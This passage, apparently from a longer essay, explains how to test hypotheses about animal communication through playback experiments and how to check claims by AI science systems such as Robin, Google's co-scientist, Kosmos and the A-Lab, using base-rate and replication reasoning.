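A theory can make a surprising prediction that comes true and still be partly false. In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel proposed that light is a wave travelling through an elastic medium. Siméon Poisson, who did not believe this, calculated that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. Physicists later gave up the elastic medium. The spot had never been good evidence for the medium because, as John Worrall argues according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prediction followed from the idea that light is a wave.

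A whale translator could succeed in the same way. If whales usually dived soon after a coda it translated as "let's go for a dive", that would support a link between the coda and diving. But the translations "I'm hungry" or "goodbye" would have predicted the dive just as well.

Some claims predict nothing that would distinguish them from their rivals. Asko Parpola, a Finnish scholar of ancient India, reads the fish sign on the Indus seals as "star", because the Tamil word *min* can mean both "fish" and "star". His colleague Iravatham Mahadevan thought the sign stood for a sea nymph. If the seals only bear names, another hundred seals with the fish sign would fit both readings, unless one of them also had a drawing that made the meaning clear.

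## Playing calls back to animals

In a playback experiment, researchers play a recorded or synthetic call to an animal and watch what it does. Playback can distinguish between explanations that recordings alone cannot. If sperm whales usually dive after a certain coda, the coda may prompt the dive, or the whales may have been about to dive anyway. Playing the coda to whales resting at the surface would help show which explanation is right.

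The founding example comes from vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. Vervets give short tonal calls when they see a leopard, low staccato grunts for a martial eagle and high-pitched "chutters" for a python. Other vervets run up trees when they hear the leopard call, look up or run into bushes at the eagle call, and look down at the python call. But the listeners might have seen the predators for themselves, so Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarms to the monkeys when no predator was there, in an experiment published in 1980.

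### How a playback experiment works

A good experiment has five steps:

1. Write down what the call is supposed to do and which response would count as a success.
2. Choose control calls that match the test calls in everything except the feature under study.
3. Collect several recordings of each kind, preferably from different callers.
4. Play them from a hidden speaker, in a varied order, with gaps long enough that the animals don't get used to them.
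5. Have someone score the responses without knowing which call the animal heard.

Seyfarth and colleagues knew what responses to expect because they had watched the monkeys for 14 months. They ran 88 trials, filming each group for ten seconds before and after a single call. A behaviour counted as a response if at least one monkey did it for longer after the call than before. The table gives the number of trials with each response when the monkeys were on the ground.

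| Recorded alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The snake result is the clearest. Monkeys looked down in 74% of trials with a snake alarm and 15% of trials with a leopard or eagle alarm, a likelihood ratio of about 4.9. Three independent trials in which a monkey looked down would give a combined ratio of about 115. The leopard result is weaker because the monkeys ran into a tree in fewer than half the trials, and the difference from eagle alarms was not significant at the usual 5% level.

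Many biologists at the time thought alarm calls showed only how frightened the caller was. A more frightened monkey might call for longer or more loudly, so the researchers made long and short versions of each alarm and equalised the loudness in a second set of trials. The three calls still produced different responses. However, the researchers do not mention blind scoring, and an observer who expected a monkey to look down might have been more likely to count a glance. Rendall (2021), in *Aping Language*, credits the experiment with starting many searches for language-like meaning in animal calls.

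### How playbacks mislead

Playing one recording many times doesn't make up for having only one recording. Suppose researchers play one alarm call and one control call to 40 monkeys, and the alarm recording includes the sound of a snapping twig. All 40 monkeys may respond more strongly to the alarm because of the twig. Biologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*, because the 40 trials compare only two recordings.

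If accidents like this are equally likely to favour either recording, a false hypothesis could pass half the time with one pair of recordings, however many monkeys take part. With ten pairs from different callers, accidents would favour the alarm in all ten about once in 1,000 experiments. *Comprehension of own and other species' alarm calls*, a study of young sooty mangabeys, used calls from different adults where possible and never played a monkey the same recording or caller twice.

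Rosenthal says in *The use of playbacks in behavioral experiments* (2019) that the loudspeaker has to reproduce the signal faithfully. This is difficult with elephant rumbles, which are partly too low for people to hear. If the loudspeaker loses the low frequencies, the call may no longer mean anything to the elephants. If it distorts the test calls more than the controls, it could also create a false difference in how the elephants respond.

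Animals also pay attention to anything new. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, King, Soltis and colleagues (2010) found that elephants retreated more from the sound of disturbed honeybees than from white noise, which served as a control. This control rules out the possibility that any sudden noise would cause the same response, but not that another kind of buzzing would. A familiar voice can also be surprising if it comes from the wrong place, so the mangabey researchers played a group member's call only when that animal was out of sight.

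Experimenters can give the answer away without meaning to. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, was responding to small movements by the people who knew the answers. In *A quick response, but not too much*, a study of how mangabeys hear exchanges of calls, the experimenter used cashew nuts to keep each monkey in place with the loudspeaker behind it, and avoided looking at the monkey during playback.

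A lack of response is harder to interpret, because an animal may understand a call but have no reason to act on it. Salis, Martin and Girard-Buttoz (2025), in *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences*, give the example of a call that means "stay put". Playback can hardly test whether animals understand this call, because an animal that obeyed it would look the same as one that ignored it.

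### Whether elephants have names

In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) combined machine learning with playback. They analysed 469 rumbles from 101 wild elephants in Kenya to 117 recipients. They knew the caller for certain in 437 of these, and they trained a program to predict from the sound which elephant the caller was addressing. It was right 27.5% of the time. As a negative control, they shuffled the acoustic measurements among the calls 10,000 times and retrained the program each time, which gave an average accuracy of 8.0%. This control accuracy is well above 1 in 117 because some elephants received far more calls than others.

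If an elephant mostly addresses one relative, the program could have guessed the recipient just by recognising the caller's voice. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls by the same caller. Two calls to the same recipient were more alike than two calls to different recipients, even after the researchers accounted for the type of relationship, the situation and the date.

The researchers then played calls to 17 elephants. Nearly all heard two calls from the same relative, played at least a week apart. The relative had originally made the test call to that elephant and the control call to another. The observers did not know which call was which until they had scored every trial. Most recordings served as the test call for one elephant and the control for another, so an unusually clear recording would have raised the responses to both kinds of call.

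| Response | Test calls compared with controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the speaker | 8.8 times the rate | 0.009 |
| Starting to call | 7.5 times the rate | 0.005 |
| Number of calls | 2.4 times as many | 0.013 |
| Becoming alert | 2.1 times the rate | 0.08 |
| Change in time spent alert | No clear difference | 0.81 |

Testing five measures makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance, and Pardo and colleagues did not correct for this. The first two results would still have been significant if they had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by five. The playbacks are good evidence that elephants can hear something in a call that depends on whom the caller is addressing.

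Whatever identifies the recipient in an elephant's call may not be a name. When the program had to recognise a recipient from callers it had not trained on, it was right only 1.1% of the time, no better than the 1.4% for shuffled measurements. Yossi Yovel, a zoologist who took no part in the study, said that a name has to be used by more than one caller (Neme, 2024, *Elephants may call each other by name, a rare trait in nature*). If someone always greeted one friend with "hi" and another with "hey", he said, the program would probably label these as the friends' names.

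The playbacks do not answer this objection. If Frida always greeted her relative Donatella with a call that meant "hey", Donatella might well come when she heard Frida make that call. The controls for relationship don't rule this out either, because Frida could have different habits with two sisters of the same age. However, the 1.1% is weak evidence against shared names. At least half of the recipients had only one recorded caller, so the program could not have learned their names from any other caller.

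A better experiment would put Donatella's supposed name in the voice of an elephant that uses a different greeting for her. Pardo and colleagues explained in The Conversation that they cannot do this yet because they don't know which part of a rumble carries the name. Researchers do know which sound to play to a bottlenose dolphin, because each dolphin has its own signature whistle, which others copy to address it.

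### Asking zebra finches to sort their calls

Julie Elie of the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to test calls that works even when an animal has no reason to run or approach. She had sorted zebra finch calls into 11 types by how they sound and what the birds are doing. In *Categorical and semantic perception of the meaning of call types*, Elie, de Witasse-Thezy and colleagues (2025) then tested whether the birds sort the calls the same way.

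A zebra finch earned seeds for listening to one type of call and could peck a button to skip the others. Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley writes that the researchers drew from about 8,000 calls by more than 30 birds, so the listeners could not succeed by memorising a few recordings. *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025) reports that 12 birds completed 73,329 trials and recognised every type of call more often than chance.

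Elie and colleagues found that finches confused calls with similar uses more often than the similarity of their sounds could explain. For example, the birds sometimes confused the soft "tet" they use to keep in touch nearby with the loud honk or whistle they use when they cannot see each other, although the two sound very different. They seldom confused the tet with an alarm call that sounds much like it.

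Not every such mistake is evidence of meaning. The birds also confused aggressive calls with distress calls, but Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches’ vocabulary* reports that Elie's program had trouble telling those apart by sound alone. The tet is better evidence because sound and use predict opposite mistakes, though the argument still assumes that the researchers' measure of similarity matches what a finch hears.

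Elie considers the mistakes proof that the birds have a mental representation of meaning. Her colleague Frédéric Theunissen told Sanders that the team had shown, indirectly, that birds "understand what they are saying". Theunissen's claim goes further than the experiment, which tested the birds only as listeners. A simpler possibility is that a finch associates both contact calls with its partner because it has often heard the partner make them. Whether that counts as understanding depends on how strictly one defines the word, but the association concerns what the calls are used for, and similar sound alone cannot explain it.

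Researchers could use this method to check an AI system's claim that two different-sounding calls mean the same thing. But it requires animals that will work for a reward in a laboratory, which rules out sperm whales.

### Experimenting on a model of whale codas

Another approach is to experiment on an AI model that has learned to imitate the animal. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) trained neural networks on 2,209 recordings of the five most common types of sperm whale coda. A generator turned random numbers and a five-number code into synthetic codas. A second network was trained to tell these from real ones, and a third to work out the code from the sound. Training therefore pushed the generator to produce realistic codas from which the third network could recover the code.

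With so few code numbers available, Beguš and colleagues reasoned, the generator would use them for the most important features of codas. They tested this by changing one number at a time. Within the range used in training, from −1 to 1, each number affected several features at once. They then raised it as high as 12.5, where its main effect began to dominate. The average effect of setting a code number to t instead of a baseline t′ is

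**effect(t) = (1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(t′))**

Y is a measured feature, such as the number of clicks, and i labels one of N = 2,500 sets of random numbers. If three sets gave 5, 6 and 5 clicks at the baseline and 8, 8 and 9 at the higher value, the effect would be 3 clicks.

One code number mainly controlled how many clicks a coda contained and how regular their timing was. Another controlled the average frequency of the clicks, and a third controlled how much that frequency varied within a coda. Biologists already classified codas by the number and timing of clicks, but earlier research had not treated the frequency features as significant. Beguš and others later looked for these features in real codas and found patterns that they compare to human vowels and diphthongs.

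The generator also made codas with more than five clicks, which were absent from its training data, and gave them more regular timing, as real whales do. But the output became noisier at extreme values, and when the click detector found several possible sets of clicks, it chose the most evenly spaced. That rule might have made the codas look more regular than they were.

This experiment on the generator is better controlled than any playback, because the researchers could run each set of random numbers at every value of the code. But it did not test how whales respond. The generator had to use features that another network could recognise, and whales may ignore some of them. For example, the frequency of a click might depend on the whale's size or its position relative to the microphone. Finding the same patterns in real codas shows that they are not artefacts of the generator, but does not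 show that they matter to whales.

The results are therefore hypotheses about whales. Researchers could test one by playing whales codas with identical timing but different frequencies. The hypothesis would become a finding if whales answered the two versions differently and other recordings gave the same result.

### Costs to the animals

Playing sounds to wild animals can harm them, and a more convincing alarm can do more harm. In *African Elephant Alarm Calls Distinguish between Threats from Humans and Bees* (2014), Soltis, King and colleagues played the voices of Samburu tribesmen to elephants, recorded the alarm calls that followed, and played those to other elephants. Both the voices and the alarm calls made elephants watchful and caused some to flee. An animal that flees loses feeding time and may become separated from its young. If it hears false alarms often enough, it may also stop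 responding to real ones.

Researchers can limit the harm by playing few calls. The team studying young mangabeys kept to two trials a week, well within the number of alarms the monkeys normally heard. *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* describes playbacks that required three people, both to meet ethical requirements and to keep the situation realistic.

Researchers can guess what a recorded alarm will do because they have seen animals respond to it, but nobody knows what a newly generated whale coda might do. Researchers play it to find out. A sensible approach would be to start with recordings of common, calm exchanges, make small changes, and stop if the whales break off feeding.

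### What would count as a conversation

Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University proposed a standard for talking to animals in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023). An AI system would have to use the animal's own signals, use them in various contexts, and get a measurable response, as if the animal were communicating with its own species. The first condition excludes training a dog to obey English words. A good imitation can meet the third, so the second is the most demanding.

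*Could Doctor Dolittle be an AI bot?* (Advanced Science News, 2023) describes a robotic honeybee that imitated the waggle dance, which bees use to direct one another to food, and got live bees to fly to the right place. The robot used the bees' own signal and they responded, but the exchange was only about food. Yovel and Rechavi think animals may communicate about only a few subjects, such as danger and courtship, which would limit any conversation however good the AI becomes.

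Others are more hopeful. Project CETI, which funded the coda model, aims to translate sperm whale communication, and the Earth Species Project is building AI models to decode the calls of many species. The Coller Dolittle Challenge offers $100,000 a year for progress and a grand prize of either $500,000 in cash or a $10 million investment for solving the whole problem. Elie won the 2026 annual prize. Jeremy Coller, who sponsors the challenge, is convinced that someone will "crack the code by 2030", according to Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026).

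More recordings and better models will probably produce many more hypotheses. But Yovel and Rechavi warn that AI easily picks up spurious correlations, so people still have to test its hypotheses on animals. There may also be less to translate than optimists hope. Shane Gero, Hal Whitehead and Luke Rendell reported in 2016 that sperm whale codas carry cues to a whale's individual identity, social unit and clan. If that is most of what codas do, many of them may mainly identify the caller or its group rather than state something.

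### Meaning or only an effect

A playback directly measures how a listener responds to a call, but not what the call means. People leave a building when they hear a smoke alarm, but that response alone doesn't show whether the sound means "fire" or "leave". The vervets' leopard alarm could likewise mean "leopard", "climb a tree" or "I am frightened".

Changing the situation can rule out some of these readings. Eagle alarms sometimes made vervets on the ground run into cover. When vervets were in trees, eagle alarms made at least one monkey run out of the tree in 5 of 17 trials, which the other two alarms never did. A fixed instruction such as "go down" or "look up" cannot explain both responses. "Eagle" can, because the safest place depends on where the monkey is. "Get away from where eagles attack" would explain them equally well, and it may be impossible to tell these two meanings apart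 by watching what monkeys do.

Researchers can also vary what the listener already knows. *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* describes an experiment in which researchers showed monkeys a model leopard or snake, then played a leopard or snake alarm. If the monkeys responded to the predator they had just seen, regardless of which alarm they heard, the call might be only a general warning whose meaning they infer from the situation.

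Playback could test parts of the imagined translation "Mother, let's go for a dive soon" in the same way. If the caller's mother dived after hearing the coda and other whales didn't, and the same held for other calves and their mothers, that would support "mother", though a calf's voice alone might be enough to bring its mother. If "let's" is right, she should wait for the calf before diving. "Soon" would be much harder to test, because a whale that dived ten minutes later might have done so anyway.

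## Testing AI hypotheses in the laboratory

A laboratory can test a proposed cause of liver scarring more directly than anyone can test a whale translation, but the experiments are slow and expensive. Somebody has to choose a few hypotheses from a long list, decide what to measure, and interpret the data. Any of these steps can make an AI system look better than it is. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

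### How Robin arrived at ripasudil

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a system called Robin that proposes drugs and analyses the experiments that test them. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. In patients, cells behind the retina become worse at swallowing the debris that light-sensitive cells shed. The project went through six steps:

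1. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms of the disease, each with a laboratory test.
2. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The winning idea was to make the retinal cells swallow more debris.
3. Robin reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked in a second tournament.
4. The researchers tested the top five. One that worked was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK.
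5. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them.
6. Ripasudil did best. It also blocks ROCK, and doctors in Japan already use it for glaucoma.

By then the researchers had tried 15 treatments. If none of them worked and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, there would be a 54% chance that at least one appeared to work. This result is probably not a false positive, because Robin's search had found a paper in which Y-27632 helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors. That paper also makes the discovery less surprising. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, and Robin's contribution was to suggest them for the dry form.

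The size of the effect is much less certain. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but in a human analysis of the same data, the increase was 1.75-fold. The instrument measures the fluorescence of one cell at a time, and the analyst has to decide which readings to count. For example, if 2% of untreated cells and 15% of treated cells pass a strict brightness cut-off, the increase is 7.5-fold. With a looser cut-off, the figures might be 20% and 35%, a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that scientists make these choices differently and that Robin's own analyses vary from run to run.

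Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. A drug could make cells swallow more beads without helping them clear the debris in a real eye. No patient or animal received ripasudil in the study, so the experiment could not show that the drug treats the disease. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which cites a 2026 publication of the Robin work, warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that leads to an experiment for a broader discovery.

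Researchers used AI to choose TNIK, an enzyme involved in lung scarring, as a drug target. The resulting drug reached Phase 2 trials, as *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) notes. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the best-performing dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is promising but needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

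### How many positive results are true

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. Their experiments detect 80% of the true ones, a figure that statisticians call the *power* of a test, and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. The 50 true hypotheses then produce 40 positive results, and the 950 false ones produce 47.5. The share of positive results that are true is

**40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%**

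So more than half the confirmed hypotheses are wrong, even though each has passed a respectable experiment. If a second laboratory repeats the experiment for every positive result, and its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, 32 true hypotheses and about 2.4 false ones will pass again:

**32 / (32 + 2.4) ≈ 93%**

Replication takes relatively few experiments, because only positive results need repeating. A laboratory that can run 1,000 experiments could use about 920 for first tests and the other 80 to repeat the positives, leaving it with about 29 true findings and 2 false ones. If it used all 1,000 for first tests, it would have 40 true findings mixed with 47 or 48 false ones, and no way to tell them apart.

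A reader can do this calculation only if the researchers report how many hypotheses they tested, because three published successes could come from three experiments or from sixty.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist uses several agents built on the Gemini model to propose hypotheses, criticise them and rewrite the ones that win a ranking tournament. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that the research had appeared in *Nature* and opened the system to individual scientists.

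One test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed the system's suggestions and chose five drugs to try on cancer cells in a dish. Three reduced the cells' survival. Doctors had already tried two of those three, binimetinib and pacritinib, in small trials on leukaemia patients, so these were not new ideas. The researchers also tested three compounds with less evidence behind them, and one, KIRA6, worked.

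Three out of five may not be an impressive result, because many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. A drug that does so may still be useless or too toxic in a patient, so the pass rate of wrong answers could be high. The oncologists may also deserve some of the credit for leaving out bad suggestions. To find out what the AI added, researchers would need to test five drugs that the same oncologists had picked without it.

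A study of liver fibrosis, or scarring, compared drug targets proposed by AI with targets chosen by a human. According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the researchers asked the AI co-scientist how drugs might reduce scarring by acting on chemical changes that control genes without altering the DNA sequence. They used a single prompt, so they at least didn't pick the best answer from repeated attempts. The system proposed three kinds of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, had picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against those failed.

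This is a better design, but five targets are too few to show that the AI chose better than Peltz. If two of the five targets work, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time. One of the successful targets, a protein called BRD4, was also already known, unlike the imagined enzyme that no specialist had suspected. Researchers had reported in 2015 that blocking BRD4 reduced liver scarring in mice, so a specialist could have found the hypothesis in the published literature.

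### Matching a result that nobody had published

The co-scientist's best-known success came from microbiology. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, that spread by packing themselves into virus-like shells. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how nearly identical islands had reached many species of bacteria. Their experiments showed that the islands make their own shells and attach tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different bacteria.

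Researchers at Imperial College London had not published their laboratory results when Google approached them. They deliberately gave Google's AI co-scientist a question they had already explored in the laboratory, according to Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references, and that the team had withheld the results because of a pending patent. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's answer.

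But earlier papers had already pointed to it. A 2023 paper given to the system described how the islands take tails from viruses. According to New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, the researchers thought at the time that an island could only take tails from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that islands could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The AI may have found the answer because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said.

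Putting the pieces together was still an achievement. Penadés tried other AI systems, and none found the answer. Some failed even when he gave them the paper that described it. But the people who wrote the introduction and chose the references already knew the answer, and could have unintentionally steered the system towards it, as someone would by asking a 1911 model about curved space. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper". One question is also too few to measure how often the system is right. Many laboratories would have to seal their unpublished answers before asking, as the organisers of protein-folding contests do, and report every failure.

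An unpublished answer is useful for this kind of test only if the AI has never seen it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude agents had found an enzyme system of unknown function with only high-level direction from scientists. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) puts the number of agents at 950. A few days later, a University of Copenhagen specialist said that the finding matched work his team had already shown to Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The enzymes could be real whoever found them first, but if the team's research reached the agents by any route, the match would not be evidence that Claude can make such discoveries by itself.

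### Which of Kosmos's statements were accurate

Edison Scientific, a company with close ties to FutureHouse, built a system called Kosmos that works from existing data and does no laboratory experiments. Given a dataset and a question, it alternates between analysis and reading for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves.

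| Type of statement | Share judged accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The low score for synthesis matters most because a discovery is usually an interpretation of several results. If a conclusion depended on three data analyses and one interpretation, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 36% of the time. The synthesis score is uncertain because it is based on only 19 statements, from three reports that Edison chose as representative. With so few statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

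Kosmos also reproduced some findings that it had not accessed. In one run, it received data on mouse brain chemistry from a study of why cooling protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which matched the original team's then-unpublished conclusion. Nine of the 15 chemicals that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the team's top 15, and the two sets of estimates were almost identical.

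This shows that Kosmos can do a competent analysis, but it is not a replication in the sense of the 93% calculation. Both analyses used the same measurements from 17 mice. If faulty equipment or a badly handled sample had distorted them, Kosmos and the original team would have made the same mistake. Kosmos also tried to rule out that the brains were making new building blocks instead of recycling old ones. Mitchener and colleagues concede that the data could not settle this, because the measurements captured the chemicals at a single moment.

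### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in California that mixes powders, heats them and uses X-rays to identify what it has made. In November 2023, Berkeley Lab announced that in 17 days the robots had made 41 of the 58 new compounds they attempted. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, called this a "staggering 71% success rate".

X-rays identify a crystal because its layers of atoms reflect them strongly only at certain angles, according to Bragg's law:

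**λ = 2d sin θ**

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance at which the layers repeat, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. At the usual wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, layers that repeat every 4 ångströms deflect the beam by about 22°. Suppose a computer predicts a compound in which layers of two metals alternate, and the pattern repeats every 8 ångströms. That compound should produce an extra peak at about 11°. If the two metals are instead mixed at random in every layer, the extra peak disappears. Chemists may have known about the mixed version for decades, and the extra peak can be so weak that software misses the difference.

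Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds the computer had predicted. They also found that software could not yet reliably interpret X-ray patterns on its own.

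A measurement can catch a false claim only if it doesn't depend on the assumption that made the claim false. Here, the prediction and the measurement both depended on the assumption that every element had its own place in the crystal. The calculations used to choose the targets made this assumption, and the software then searched the X-ray data for the predicted crystals. A product in which elements shared places could therefore be mistaken for the ordered one.

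Repeating a faulty measurement does not help much either. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, suppose half of the 47.5 false positives come from a measurement fault that recurs every time. After one replication with the same method, about 25 false findings and 32 true ones would remain. Only 56% of the findings confirmed twice would be true, compared with 93% if all the false positives were due to chance.

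According to Chemistry World, Ceder replied that a person could certainly interpret the X-ray patterns better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the automation, but it doesn't support the claim about new materials, which depends on what was in the powder.

The team later checked the patterns by hand. The *Author Correction* in *Nature* says that the platform was right about 36 of 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive. It also explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The two sides still disagree about how many products matched their targets, but the team no longer claims to have discovered 41 materials that nobody had made before.

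Others have since made a similar mistake. Microsoft presented a compound as a proof of concept for MatterGen, its generative model for designing new materials. According to *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026), the compound was a known mixed material that was already in the model's training data.

### Proteins tested by outside laboratories

The most convincing laboratory test of 2026 checked a modest claim with independent measurements. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to target proteins, as many medicines do. Claude decided where on each target to attach, ran specialist design programs and chose which designs to submit. The researchers gave it no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and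 Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. When each model handled many targets at once, the success rate was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical for the field, although that average covers other targets and older methods. A public competition that Adaptyv had held for a protein called RBX1 provides a closer comparison. When Mythos Preview worked on RBX1 alone, 40% of its designs succeeded, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs.

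The complete failure on one target, a bacterial protein called MBP, makes the successes on the others easier to believe. None of the 90 designs for MBP was confirmed to bind. If the laboratories' test wrongly passed 5% of useless designs, 90 failures in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. MBP therefore served as an accidental negative control, and it suggests that the false-positive rate is well below 5%. The rate could be higher for other targets, especially sticky ones. This matters most for a target called BBF-14, where only three designs passed, so a few false positives could account for the whole success.

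Anthropic originally chose 16 targets but dropped one because the protein clumped and stuck indiscriminately, which made the results inconclusive. Removing a target after seeing the data can make a system look better than it is, but here it makes little difference, since Claude succeeded on 14 of 16 even if the dropped target counts as a failure. Adaptyv has released the sequences and measurements, so other laboratories can make the same proteins and check them.

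This test is convincing partly because Anthropic claimed little more than the laboratories measured. It claimed that the proteins bind, and the laboratories measured binding. Anthropic says this is only the first step towards a drug and that it plans further measurements to confirm the results.

### More hypotheses than experiments

In mathematics, a computer can often check a proof as soon as an AI has written it, so thousands of wrong attempts do little harm. Biology has no such check. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a report by MIT and Google found that AI has made hypotheses easy to generate and turned experiments into the bottleneck.

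Suppose an AI system expands the list of 1,000 hypotheses to 10,000, but only 50 are true, as before, and laboratories can still test only 1,000. If they choose at random, they will test about five true hypotheses and get four true positives and about 50 false positives. Only 7% of positive results will be true, compared with 46% before. A replication raises the figure only to 56%.

A good ranking could prevent this. If the AI put 25 of the 50 true hypotheses in its top 1,000, about 29% of positive results would be true. To get back to 46%, it would have to put all 50 there. The extra hypotheses are worth having if they include true ones that people would have missed, but the AI would have to rank those highly too.

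Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) found in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that research ideas are hard to rank by reading them. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea about language technology to carry out. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores, out of 10, with the scores that other reviewers had given the written ideas.

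| Measure | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, which shows that expert readers had overrated the AI ideas. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but the difference was not significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse. Scores on paper were mostly only weakly related to scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that sounded more exciting tended to turn out less exciting.

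Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may have better ideas. They may also be better at making weak ideas sound good, which matters because Robin and the co-scientist both use language models to rank proposals that language models wrote. Their developers could measure how well the ranking works by also testing hypotheses drawn at random from the rest of the list. If 20 of the top 100 hypotheses passed and only 5 of the random 100 did, the ranking would be saving the laboratory a lot of work. If only 6 of the top 100 passed, compared with 5 of the random 100, the ranking would be adding almost nothing, but a laboratory that tested only the top-ranked hypotheses could not tell without the random sample.

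## Comparing answers reached independently

A second laboratory's result is useful because its mistakes are unlikely to match the first's. The same reasoning applies to questions that no laboratory can settle. If two people independently give the same answer, either both are right or both have made the same mistake. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right when people rarely make the same mistake.

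### Four sealed translations

In the 1850s Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British army officer, said they could read Akkadian cuneiform, the wedge-shaped writing of Assyria and Babylon. Many people doubted them because both men said a single sign could have several sounds. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* (2025) mentions a critic who calculated that the eight signs Hincks took for "Nebuchadnezzar" could be read in 393,216 ways.

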